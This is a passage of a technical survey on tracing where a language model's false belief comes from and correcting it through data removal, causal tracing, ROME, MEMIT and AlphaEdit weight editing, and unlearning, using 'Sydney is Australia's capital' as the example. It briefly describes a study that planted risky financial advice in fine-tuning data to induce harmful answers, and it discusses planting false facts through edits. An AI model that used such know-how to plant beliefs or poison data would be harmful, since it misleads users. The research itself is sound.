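Jiao and colleagues also ran the test on true facts from an older benchmark. BM25 placed 78 to 87% of the supporting examples in its first 50 results, while LESS placed only 4 to 17% there. Yet the models answered 36 to 49% of the questions correctly after retraining without BM25's top ten results, and only 29 to 37% after retraining without LESS's top ten. This agrees with the TrackStar experiments, which measured the effect of only one training step.

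### Facts that survive the removal of their sources

Real facts are much harder to remove than planted ones. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one small model from scratch on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, using only those whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training data. A model had to rank the right answer first in three different wordings.

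For the facts a model had learned, the team deleted every sentence that contained both names. They also deleted sentences with only one of the names if that name appeared fewer than 30,000 times. They then trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% on the open text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia.

These net changes combine larger losses and gains. The first model had learned about 113 facts. Its filtered counterpart lost 52 of them but gained about 30 others. On Wikipedia, the filtered model lost 261 of about 660 facts and gained about 158. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the gains came from weaker competition between answers. With "Warsaw" filtered out, for example, "Prague" could become the model's answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. But they used a single seed and a different data order for each model, so some of the gains and losses may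 be ordinary variation between runs. Even if filtering caused every loss, more than half of the learned facts survived it.

The filtering worked better on grammar. When the team removed all sentences with a particular construction, the larger models scored at or below chance on three of the four constructions tested. Facts seem to have more indirect support. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact in the Wikipedia model, 66% contained only one of the two names and 19% contained both.

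*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result for Persian text. After researchers removed the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, a model still predicted many of the facts correctly in Persian. Removing a similar amount of text but keeping the evidence for the facts hardly changed accuracy.

Filtering can succeed when it covers a whole field. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from pretraining data. This was highly effective at reducing medical ability, and the effect grew with model size. Such a filter probably also removes much of the indirect evidence. The equivalent for the Sydney belief would be to remove Australian geography, but then the model wouldn't learn about Canberra either.

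Redundancy also makes single documents hard to judge. Suppose 1,000 posts state the falsehood and any 200 are enough to teach it. Removing one post has no effect, and neither does removing 800. Every post appears harmless when tested alone, although together they caused the belief. Partial removal can fail for real facts too. In the retraining test by Yu and colleagues, even the best ranking lowered accuracy by only 46%.

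### What one passage does in pretraining

To measure the effect of a single passage, Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 models with 124 million weights from scratch, one for each combination of eight seeds and four versions of the data. Three versions replaced one row of text at step 200 of 9,536 with a row containing a 194-token passage. In the first, the passage was about Jimmie Nicol, whom the other training text mentions four times; in the second, it was about an invented person called Gizmo Harrington; and in the third, it was a string of random characters. The fourth version was unchanged. Models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until that step.

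Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two readable passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other. The difference in loss was 0.039 per token for the invented person and 0.044 for Nicol, with the same direction in all eight seeds. By the end of training, neither difference was detectable. The experiment would probably have detected the effect for the invented person if it had lasted at its original size, but for Nicol it could reliably detect only differences of 0.079 or more, so a smaller effect may have remained.

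The weights of the changed and unchanged models kept moving apart even as the effect on the passage faded. By the end, the distance between them was 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds. Random characters moved the weights about as far as readable text did, so the distance doesn't show what the model learned.

The experiment also shows why comparing with an unchanged model is not enough. At the end of training, the largest difference from the unchanged models was on a passage that the changed models had never seen. Speck and Shepard attribute this to a general drift shared by all the changed models. A comparison model trained with random documents removed helps control for this drift.

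The passage appeared only once, early in the training of a small model, so the experiment doesn't rule out lasting effects from later or repeated exposure. But the result makes it unlikely that a single post caused a belief that arose in pretraining.

### Taught or merely elicited

Sometimes removal fails because the suspected stage of training didn't teach the behavior. Researchers tested this on a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights, using an adapter and about 25,000 fine-tuning examples. They studied broad behaviors, not facts. These included presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing requests. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, probes, comparisons of hidden states, and a language model that judged each example. Then they removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the results with those from removing examples at random.

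For most behaviors, removing the top-ranked examples rarely reduced the behavior more than removing random ones. Training on coding examples alone, or on reasoning examples alone, also produced many of the behaviors. Targeted removal did reduce refusal, and refusal came back when the researchers added the examples ranked highest for it to the coding-only data. Adding examples is a useful second test because it shows whether they are enough to produce a behavior, while removal only shows whether they are necessary.

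The ranking methods had worked better on a planted dataset, in which the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on this mixture gave harmful answers to other questions 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random reduced this to 13.9%. Choosing the examples with EK-FAC reduced it only slightly further, to 12.2%, but choosing them with the probe reduced it to 2.7%, and with the language-model judge to 0%. The judge had found 97% of the planted examples.

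The researchers' best explanation is that fine-tuning mostly elicited behaviors the model had already acquired. To check this, they took answers from a fully fine-tuned Olmo 3, cut them off just before a behavior appeared, and had the earlier model continue them. The earlier model also showed most of the behaviors. Only refusal and validating feelings seemed to be new, yet filtering didn't work well for validating feelings either, so the explanation is incomplete.

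A factual error can arise in a similar way. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces one Gemini model's confusion about dates after supervised fine-tuning largely to the teacher model, whose answers served as training examples. The new model could pick up the error even if the training data had no small set of visibly wrong examples for a filter to catch. For the Sydney belief, the developer should compare the probabilities of "Sydney" and "Canberra" before and after fine-tuning. If the earlier model already gives "Sydney" the higher probability, removing fine-tuning examples is unlikely to help.

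### What to report as the cause

A set of documents is the root cause of the belief if retraining without them weakens it much more than retraining without randomly chosen documents does. The case is stronger if adding the suspected documents to the training data of a model that lacks the belief also produces it. Other results should be reported differently.

| Result | Probable cause | What to report |
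|---|---|---|
| The belief nearly disappears when a small set of documents is gone | Those documents | The list and the size of the effect |
| The belief weakens only after the removal of very many similar documents | Many redundant sources | The type of document and a rough number |
| The belief survives without any statement of it, but weakens without certain true pages | A pattern that the model extended too far | The pattern, with no document named as false |
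| The belief weakens when pages about Canberra are added | Too little information about the true answer | The gap in the data |
| The belief was present before the suspected stage | An earlier stage | The earliest checkpoint that shows it |

If no removal has a clear effect, the report should state how large an effect the test could have detected. With the standard error of 3.5 points from the first table, the developer would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 10 points. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed, so failing to find a source would not show that none exists.

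In the illustrative Sydney test, 1,000 documents account for about 23 of the 54 percentage points. The rest may come from posts that the search missed, facts about other capitals, or both. Filtering out the 1,000 documents before training the next model is therefore worthwhile but probably won't be enough to prevent the belief.

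## Editing the weights that store the fact

Locate-and-edit methods can repair the model that already answers "Sydney" with less computation than retraining. They find the weights that produce that answer and change them directly with a calculated update. The developer needs to know the right answer but not where the wrong one came from.

### Causal tracing

Editing methods usually treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, which here are Australia, "has the capital" and Sydney. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a model retrieves the object when given the subject. In every layer, attention and a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) each add to every token's hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP processes each token separately.

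Causal tracing compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model mostly loses the answer.
3. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. The rest of the calculation continues from there.

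The effect of that hidden state is

P(answer | noise, one state restored) − P(answer | noise)

If the effect is large, the state carries enough information about the fact to bring the answer back.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, had stated correctly. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half the loss. Restoring a single MLP output at this token did almost nothing, so the team restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. Restoring MLP outputs this way recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

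These are averages, and some facts differ from them. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was the first word, "Windows". In other cases, no subject token was decisive. A developer tracing the Sydney belief would measure the probability of "Sydney" to find where the model retrieves the falsehood.

### Middle layers as key-value stores

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first turns the hidden state into a long list of numbers, the key. The second, W, turns the key into another list, the value, which the MLP adds to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues propose that at the last token of the subject, the key identifies the subject and the value supplies the information the model has stored about it. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. On this view, correcting a fact means changing W so that the same key produces a different value.

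Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), first computes a key k\* by placing the subject, "Australia", after 50 short random texts, running the model on each, and averaging the resulting keys. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Canberra" when v\* replaces the MLP's output at the "Australia" token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Australia is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats Australia as a country.

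The last step calculates the new weights. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already handles, and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that W is the best least-squares fit to WK ≈ V, so

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The new matrix W′ should keep the same error as small as possible while meeting one strict condition, W′k\* = v\*. Lagrange's method for minimizing under a condition gives

W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

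where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for K Kᵀ, leaves (W′ − W) C = Λ k\*ᵀ, or

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Putting this into the condition W′k\* = v\* gives

Λ = (v\* − W k\*) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

The numerator is the difference between the value the layer should produce and the one it produces now. C is the covariance of the layer's existing keys and shows which directions are most common among them. Nobody has the full list of keys, so the team estimated C from Wikipedia text. The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

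### What an edit does to other keys

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers, W is the identity matrix, and so is C. The key for Australia is (1, 0), and its new value should be (0, 1). At present the layer returns (1, 0), so the difference is (−1, 1), and the formula gives

W′ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 0], [1, 0]] = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) is at a right angle to the edited key, and its value stays at (0, 1). The key (0.6, 0.8) partly overlaps with the edited one. Its value was (0.6, 0.8) and is now (0, 1.4), so it has moved by (−0.6, 0.6), which is 0.6 of the full change. In general, a key k receives this share of the change:

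share = (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

Suppose (0.6, 0.8) is the key that the model computes for Australia in an unusually worded question. The edit should apply in full, but this key gets only 60% of the change, which may not be enough to make "Canberra" more probable than "Sydney". If the same key instead belongs to New Zealand, the edit shouldn't apply at all, but the model may start to call Canberra the capital of New Zealand. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it depends only on how much the keys overlap.

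The edit may also change the model's answers to other questions about Australia. The key k\* identifies the country rather than the question, so the new value also feeds into answers about its largest city or currency. The search for v\* is designed only to produce the new answer and to preserve what the model predicts after "Australia is a".

The edit also works in only one direction. The reversed question on the test panel, "Of which country, if any, is Sydney the capital?", depends on the key for Sydney, which the edit didn't target. Meng and colleagues note that each direction needs its own edit.

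"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to plant in models. After the edits to GPT-2 XL, the planted answer was more probable than the true one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the original wording, but the true answer remained more probable for only 40.4% of similar subjects.

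This scoring method is lenient because the planted answer only has to become more likely than the true one, even if the model would actually answer something else. The edited model also made up details to fit the planted fact. After the team changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME makes one edit at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, makes many edits together and spreads them over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives its update for one layer as

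Δ = (V₁ − W K₁) K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and new values of all the edits. ROME enforces the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT weighs it against the existing keys. In the two-number example, C + K₁K₁ᵀ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, so this layer makes only half the change.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to protect existing knowledge completely. It collects the keys K₀ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the directions that don't overlap with any of them, called the null space. A projection matrix P restricts the update to those directions, so ΔP K₀ = 0 and the protected keys keep their values. In practice, hardly any direction has exactly zero overlap, so the method uses directions with very little overlap.

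The table shows the share of the change that each key receives. In this example, AlphaEdit protects the key (0.6, 0.8), and the calculation leaves out AlphaEdit's penalty on large updates.

| Key | ROME | MEMIT, one layer | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8), the overlapping key | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| (0, 1), the key at a right angle | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |

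AlphaEdit preserves the layer's output for the protected key but changes its output for the third key, which ROME had left unchanged. Protecting the third key too would leave no direction free for the edit. A real layer has thousands of directions, but AlphaEdit still protects only the chosen facts, and protecting more of them leaves fewer directions for the edit.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits, in successive batches, to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit then scored 98.9% on the edited statements, 94.2% on paraphrases and 67.9% on similar subjects. MEMIT scored 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6%. AlphaEdit did much better, but the unedited model had scored 89.5% on similar subjects, so even AlphaEdit changed many answers that should have stayed the same.

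### Does the location matter?

Locate-and-edit methods seem to assume that an edit works best where the model stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used tracing to estimate where GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, stores each of 652 facts, then edited each fact in nine layers. The correlation between the size of the tracing effect in a layer and the success of edits there was slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero in most other layers.

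The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME achieved 99% of the possible gain in the new answer's probability when editing layer 6, and over 96% in every other layer tested except the last.

Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored edits on paraphrases and on similar subjects, and when they used another dataset and another model. This addresses the possible objection that tracing has little left to explain when nearly every edit succeeds. Because inserting a new fact is a different task from finding an old one, they also tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation.

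A better defence of tracing is that it works on average. Meng and colleagues found that edits generalized best at the last subject token in the middle layers, where average tracing effects were also large. Hase and colleagues agree that tracing helped reveal the role of this token. The two results are compatible because tracing many facts can identify a good region to edit, even though tracing the Sydney belief wouldn't show the developer which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues caution that they used short English prompts and two older models, so larger models might behave differently.

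One suggested explanation is that layers add information step by step, and an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. An edit can therefore succeed even if the original association remains elsewhere in the weights.

Developers should describe a successful edit as overriding the answer in this model, not as repairing the root cause. Its success doesn't show that the edited weights had stored the falsehood, let alone which documents had put it there. Those documents also remain in the training data, so the next model may learn the same falsehood.

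### HalluEditBench: starting from real errors

Many tests of editing don't check whether the model makes the error in the first place. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that Llama 2 7B already answered 37 to 61% of the questions in three common datasets correctly before any edit. (These are not the Huang and colleagues who paired countries with programming languages.)

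They built a new benchmark, HalluEditBench, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They turned facts with a single right answer into questions, put them to three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and kept those that a model answered wrongly. This gave 12,619 to 14,366 errors per model, of which they used about 2,000 each. They then tested seven methods on five measures:

- Efficacy is the share of the original questions that the model now answers correctly. It was 0% before editing.
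- Generalization is accuracy on other forms of the question, such as rephrased, reversed, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.
- Portability is accuracy on questions that need the fact as one of up to six steps.
- Locality is the share of answers to other questions about the same subject that stay the same.
- Robustness is how often the model sticks to the correction over ten rounds in which the user disputes it.

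ROME and MEMIT edit weights as described above. FT-L, FT-M and LoRA are forms of fine-tuning. ICE puts the correct fact in the prompt and GRACE stores corrections in a separate memory, so neither changes the original weights. The efficacy column shows how the methods generally rank across the three models.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Portability | Locality | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
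| GRACE | Best | Worse on all question types | Mostly worse than unedited | Below 40% on two models | Low |
| ICE | 2nd | Better | Slightly better | About 60% on Llama 3 | Low |
| LoRA | 3rd | Worse on some types | Mostly worse | Below 40% on two models | Not high |
| ROME | 4th | Little gain, or worse | Mostly worse | Below 40% on two models | High on two models |
| MEMIT | 5th | Little gain, or worse | Mostly worse | Below 40% on two models | High on two models |
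| FT-M | 6th, about 60% on two models | Little gain, or worse | Mostly worse | About 80% on Mistral | Low on Llama 2 |
| FT-L | 7th, varies widely | Worse on some types | Mostly worse | Below 40% on two models | Low on Llama 2 |

No method did well on everything. ROME's and MEMIT's corrections held up under pressure on Llama 3 and Mistral, but every method was much less robust on Llama 2. The poor locality scores are consistent with the concern about keys. In one example, editing the model's answer about OpenAI's chief scientist shouldn't change its answer about the chief executive, but both questions use the key for OpenAI. However, the locality score penalizes any changed answer, even one that changes from wrong to right.

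The unedited models answered some of the other forms of the question correctly, so not every error in the benchmark was a stable false belief. This may also help explain why generalization improved so little, since some answers were already right before editing.

### How tests inflated the success rate

Yang, Sun and colleagues (July 2025) reported in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that editing methods corrected 38.5% of a model's errors on average, compared with 96.8% in earlier evaluations. They collected 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets, kept those a model got wrong, and made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. On Llama 2 7B, the success rates were 61.1% for FT-M, 58.5% for ROME, 55.2% for MEMIT, 33.3% for MEND (which trains a second network to calculate the edits), 21.6% for WISE (which stores new facts in added weights) and 1.2% for GRACE.

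The difference came mainly from how earlier studies had tested the models. In normal use, each token a model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Earlier tests instead used teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds in the question together with the correct answer and reads off the model's prediction at each position of that answer (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026).

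Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and each name is one token. A model that still believes Einstein won might answer a user with "Albert Einstein". In a teacher-forced test, the same model gets the first token wrong, but the tester then supplies "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" easy to guess, and then "Conrad", which makes "Röntgen" even easier. The model still scores two out of three.

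Teacher forcing also reveals where the answer ends, and cutting the output at that length hides any errors that follow. When they generated text freely, edited models often gave the right answer and then continued. One kept repeating Röntgen's full name. Another, when asked on which day April Fools' Day ends at noon, began with the expected answer, "April 1st", but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

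Yang and colleagues separated these effects on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 questions preceded by normal task instructions. The first two columns give the share of matching tokens. For the last two, another model judged whether the whole answer was right.

| Method | Correct tokens fed in | Model's own tokens | Cut to the correct length | Model stops by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
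| MEMIT | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| FT-M | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| WISE | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |

For ROME, feeding in the correct tokens added about 8 points to the score, and cutting the answer to the right length added about 23. Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most serious flaw because it gives away both the content and the length of the correct answer. The strict test may be harsh on a model that answers correctly and then adds something irrelevant, but a user would see that addition too.

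These results also explain how GRACE could come first in HalluEditBench and last here. Its stored corrections apply to questions very close to the one used for the edit. With the correct tokens fed in, GRACE scored 99.8% on the bare question but only 41.2% when task instructions preceded it. A method can therefore look excellent on a test that repeats the exact question used for the edit.

### Damage from repeated edits

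Correcting one false belief can take more than one edit. The Sydney belief needs a separate edit for the reversed direction and perhaps others for other languages, and the developer will need more if they later find further errors. Each edit also slightly affects other keys, and these effects add up.

Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 consecutive edits, the methods other than FT-M had an average success rate of only 9.3%, with ROME and MEMIT at 0.2% or less. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in one batch, but even then it corrected fewer than 30%. When the team split 100 edits into five batches, the first batch worked well initially but lost much of its effect as they applied the later ones. An earlier study, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), found that ROME forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT, but that both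 steadily degraded the model's answers about subjects similar to the edited ones.

AlphaEdit keeps working through more edits, though not indefinitely. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original success rates at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, the score on edited statements had fallen to 48 or 49% in all four models tested. That is about what chance would give, since the score only measures which of two answers is more probable. GPT-J was back at 98% by 10,000 edits, which the researchers could not explain.

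General abilities also declined. The Llama 3 model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by the 10,000th edit. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

Even at 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit's success rate depended on the model. It was 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B, but the method failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the models' design is the cause. Gemma 2, for example, rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, and the editing formula doesn't account for this rescaling.

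They also noticed that edited models with excellent scores sometimes wrote incoherent text. They could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this. Either way, the developer should read some of the edited model's longer answers as well as compare the probabilities of "Sydney" and "Canberra".

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation for the damage. Hidden states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts them by c in a certain direction, the relative change is

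R = |c| / (typical size of the hidden states in that direction)

A shift of 0.01 is negligible where the typical size is 1, but ten times the normal signal where the typical size is 0.001. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single edit often gave R above 1 in many directions. Larger R was associated with less reliable edits for ROME and MEMIT, but not for AlphaEdit. Distortion and failures both increase with the number of edits, so this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

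### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which gives an old belief more chances to reappear. Ren and colleagues edited a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion weights and let it generate answers normally. They compared this with SCR, a method that stores the new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt without changing the weights.

| Method | One edit: same question | One edit: paraphrase | Many edits in a row: same question |
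|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| ROME | 36% | 42% | 1% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 24% | 46% |
| SCR | 85% | 84% | 90% |

In some cases, the edit produced the right next token, but the model's reasoning then returned to the old fact. In others, the model invented a plausible explanation for the new fact. ROME also damaged mathematical reasoning. Average accuracy fell by 2.7 points after ten edits and to nearly zero after 100, whereas AlphaEdit caused little loss.

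Despite its lead, SCR leaves the false belief in the model, which will fall back on it whenever the search fails to find the stored fact. Retrieval also makes each answer slower. ICE, which likewise puts the fact in the prompt, had low robustness in HalluEditBench when users disputed the correction. For a developer who mainly wants correct answers, SCR may still be a better choice than an edit.

*CRANE* (2026) argues that standard scores miss many failed edits in reasoning models that process both images and text, because the scores don't cover the reasoning. Its tests also check whether the reasoning supports the new answer. For example, a model edited to correct the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital might reason for several lines as if Sydney were still the capital, then answer "Canberra". The developer would notice only by reading the reasoning.

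Ren and colleagues also ran checks on larger models, up to Qwen3-14B. A single edit could succeed more or less often in leading commercial models, which are much larger.

### Correct but less confident

Even a successful edit may leave the new answer with a modest probability. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, measured the difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy:

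miscalibration = average probability of the answers − share of correct answers

If a model is right 90% of the time but gives its answers an average probability of 0.6, it is underconfident, with a score of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. In tests on ten models with 3 to 8 billion weights, ROME usually made models more underconfident on paraphrased questions. So did IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an edit counts as complete once the new answer is more probable than the alternatives, so its probability isn't raised further. Versions of the models trained on human feedback had tended to be overconfident before editing, so the shift towards underconfidence partly corrected them.

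This matters because chatbots usually draw tokens at random. Suppose an edit leaves "Canberra" with a probability of 0.50 and "Sydney" with 0.30. A test that always takes the most probable token, like the one Yang and colleagues used, would count this edit as a success, but users would still see "Sydney" in about three answers out of ten.

### Applying an edit to the Sydney belief

A developer who decides to edit should first save a copy of the original weights and prepare all the corrections, including at least "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and, for the other direction, "Sydney is the capital of New South Wales". MEMIT can make them in one batch, which avoids some of the damage from repeated edits. The developer should choose a layer where edits to other facts in the same model have worked well, since tracing this belief wouldn't help to choose one.

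The developer then repeats the test panel, without limiting answers to a length based on the right answer. The developer checks questions about Sydney's size and Australia's other cities especially closely, because they share the edited keys. For comparison, the developer can take a second copy of the model and make an edit that should change nothing, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". If answers to the unrelated control questions get worse in that copy too, the editing method is damaging this model regardless of which fact is edited.

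The rows to check most closely are those that use the fact without asking for it directly. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) found that edits work much better on the edited fact than on facts that follow from it, and Slocum and colleagues found that edited facts scored low on their measures of belief depth. If the model now names Canberra but still says that Australia's capital is on the coast, the edit has corrected one answer without removing the false belief.

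## Unlearning the belief

Machine unlearning starts with examples of what to remove, such as posts that call Sydney the capital of Australia, and changes the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned them. Weight editing instead starts with the right answer and forces the model to produce it. Much of the early work on unlearning was meant to help developers comply with privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data, which is a different task from removing a belief.

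### Deleting data and deleting knowledge

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define each task by comparison with a retrained model. Let D be the training data, S the examples that the developer has marked for removal (the forget set), and S⁺ all the examples in D that express the same thing. The goals are then

untraining: match a model trained on D without S

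unlearning: match a model trained on D without S⁺

Posts outside S could still teach the belief, as in the earlier example of redundant posts, so even perfect untraining may leave it in place. A false belief calls for unlearning in the second sense, which also removes the effect of posts that nobody found. It also needs a different test from privacy, where researchers often check whether an attacker can tell that certain examples were in the training data. A model could pass that check for every post in S and still answer "Sydney".

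Even the second definition doesn't fit every false belief, because it assumes a specific set of examples taught the belief. A belief the model inferred from other capitals has no such set. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition to cases where removing a well-defined set of examples gives a meaningful comparison. In other cases, the developer has to define success by the results on the test panel.

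### Training in reverse

The basic method is gradient ascent, the same reverse training that UnTrac uses, here applied to the forget set. Developers usually add a retain term, which is the ordinary loss on text that the model should still predict well. They minimize

average of log P(y | x) over the forget set + λ · average of −log P(y | x) over the retain set

where x is a prompt, y is a response and λ sets the weight of the retain term. For the Sydney model, the forget set would pair questions about the capital with "Sydney". The retain set would include questions about Sydney's size and about other capitals.

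Without the retain term, ascent soon ruins the model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) traces this to the loss, which has no upper limit. Each halving of a probability adds 0.69 to the loss, however small the probability already is, so the training never reaches an end point. The gradient doesn't shrink either. For the score behind "Sydney", it is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability of "Sydney", so it is largest once the model has stopped giving that answer. Because the same weights produce the rest of the model's text, its other answers deteriorate into gibberish as the weights keep changing. A retain term helps, but the ascent term tends to outweigh it.

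Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade. It minimizes

(2/β) · average of log[1 + (P(y | x) / P₀(y | x))^β]

over the forget set, where P₀ is the probability in the original model and β is a constant. The method comes from training on pairs of better and worse answers, with the better answers left out. Its gradient is the gradient of plain ascent multiplied by

weight = 2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β)

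The table shows the push on the score for "Sydney" when β is 1.

| Probability of "Sydney" | Plain ascent | NPO weight | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (original model) | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.055 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.0055 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

As β approaches 0, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's parameters drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

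They also tested the methods on TOFU, a dataset about 200 invented authors. They trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on all 200, then tried to make it forget 10% of them. Forgetting counted as meaningful if a statistical test could not distinguish the model's scores from those of a model that had not been trained on the authors to be forgotten. Only NPO with a retain term passed while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Plain ascent came closest to passing early in training, then quickly got worse, so a developer would have to stop it at the right moment, which varied from case to case.

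### Where the probability goes

In these tests, the best unlearned model answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but incorrectly. This is good for privacy but bad for a developer who wants the model to answer "Canberra".

Neither objective has a term that raises the probability of the right answer. Lowering "Sydney" from 0.55 to 0.05 moves 0.50 of probability to other answers. If they shared it in proportion to their current probabilities, "Canberra" would rise from 0.35 to 0.74. But neither objective enforces that split, and in a model with a firmer false belief, the second most likely answer could be "Melbourne".

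The freed probability may also go to other wordings of the same falsehood. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the RepT team) calls this the squeezing effect. In one example, the model was supposed to forget that a TOFU author writes her books in English. NPO lowered the probability of the original sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, and standard scores suggested success, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English." After plain gradient ascent, the model answered another question by repeating the word "always", which scored as perfect forgetting.

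To counter the squeezing effect, Li and colleagues also suppress the model's current most likely answers, either token by token or as whole responses. This made the model forget more than earlier methods did and caused less damage, but it still does not teach the model the true answer.

### Suppressing the beliefs behind a wrong answer

In *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025) suppress false beliefs and strengthen true ones in the same training. They first have the model generate the belief behind an answer. The prompt contains the question, the words "The concise fact to solve the problem is that", a blank for the model to fill, and then the answer. They treat the generated text as the false belief when the prompt ends with the model's own wrong answer, and as the true belief when it ends with the right answer.

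The text in the blank should follow naturally from the question and also make the answer likely. In symbols, the method looks for the belief b that maximizes

P(b | question) · P(answer | question, b)

An ordinary search builds b token by token using only the first factor. To account for the second, Niwa and colleagues take the eight most probable next tokens, let the model complete the text after each one, and measure how probable the answer then is. They rank the tokens by a weighted sum of the two log-probabilities and keep the best four. With their settings, the weight on the first factor falls only from about 57% to 43% as the text grows.

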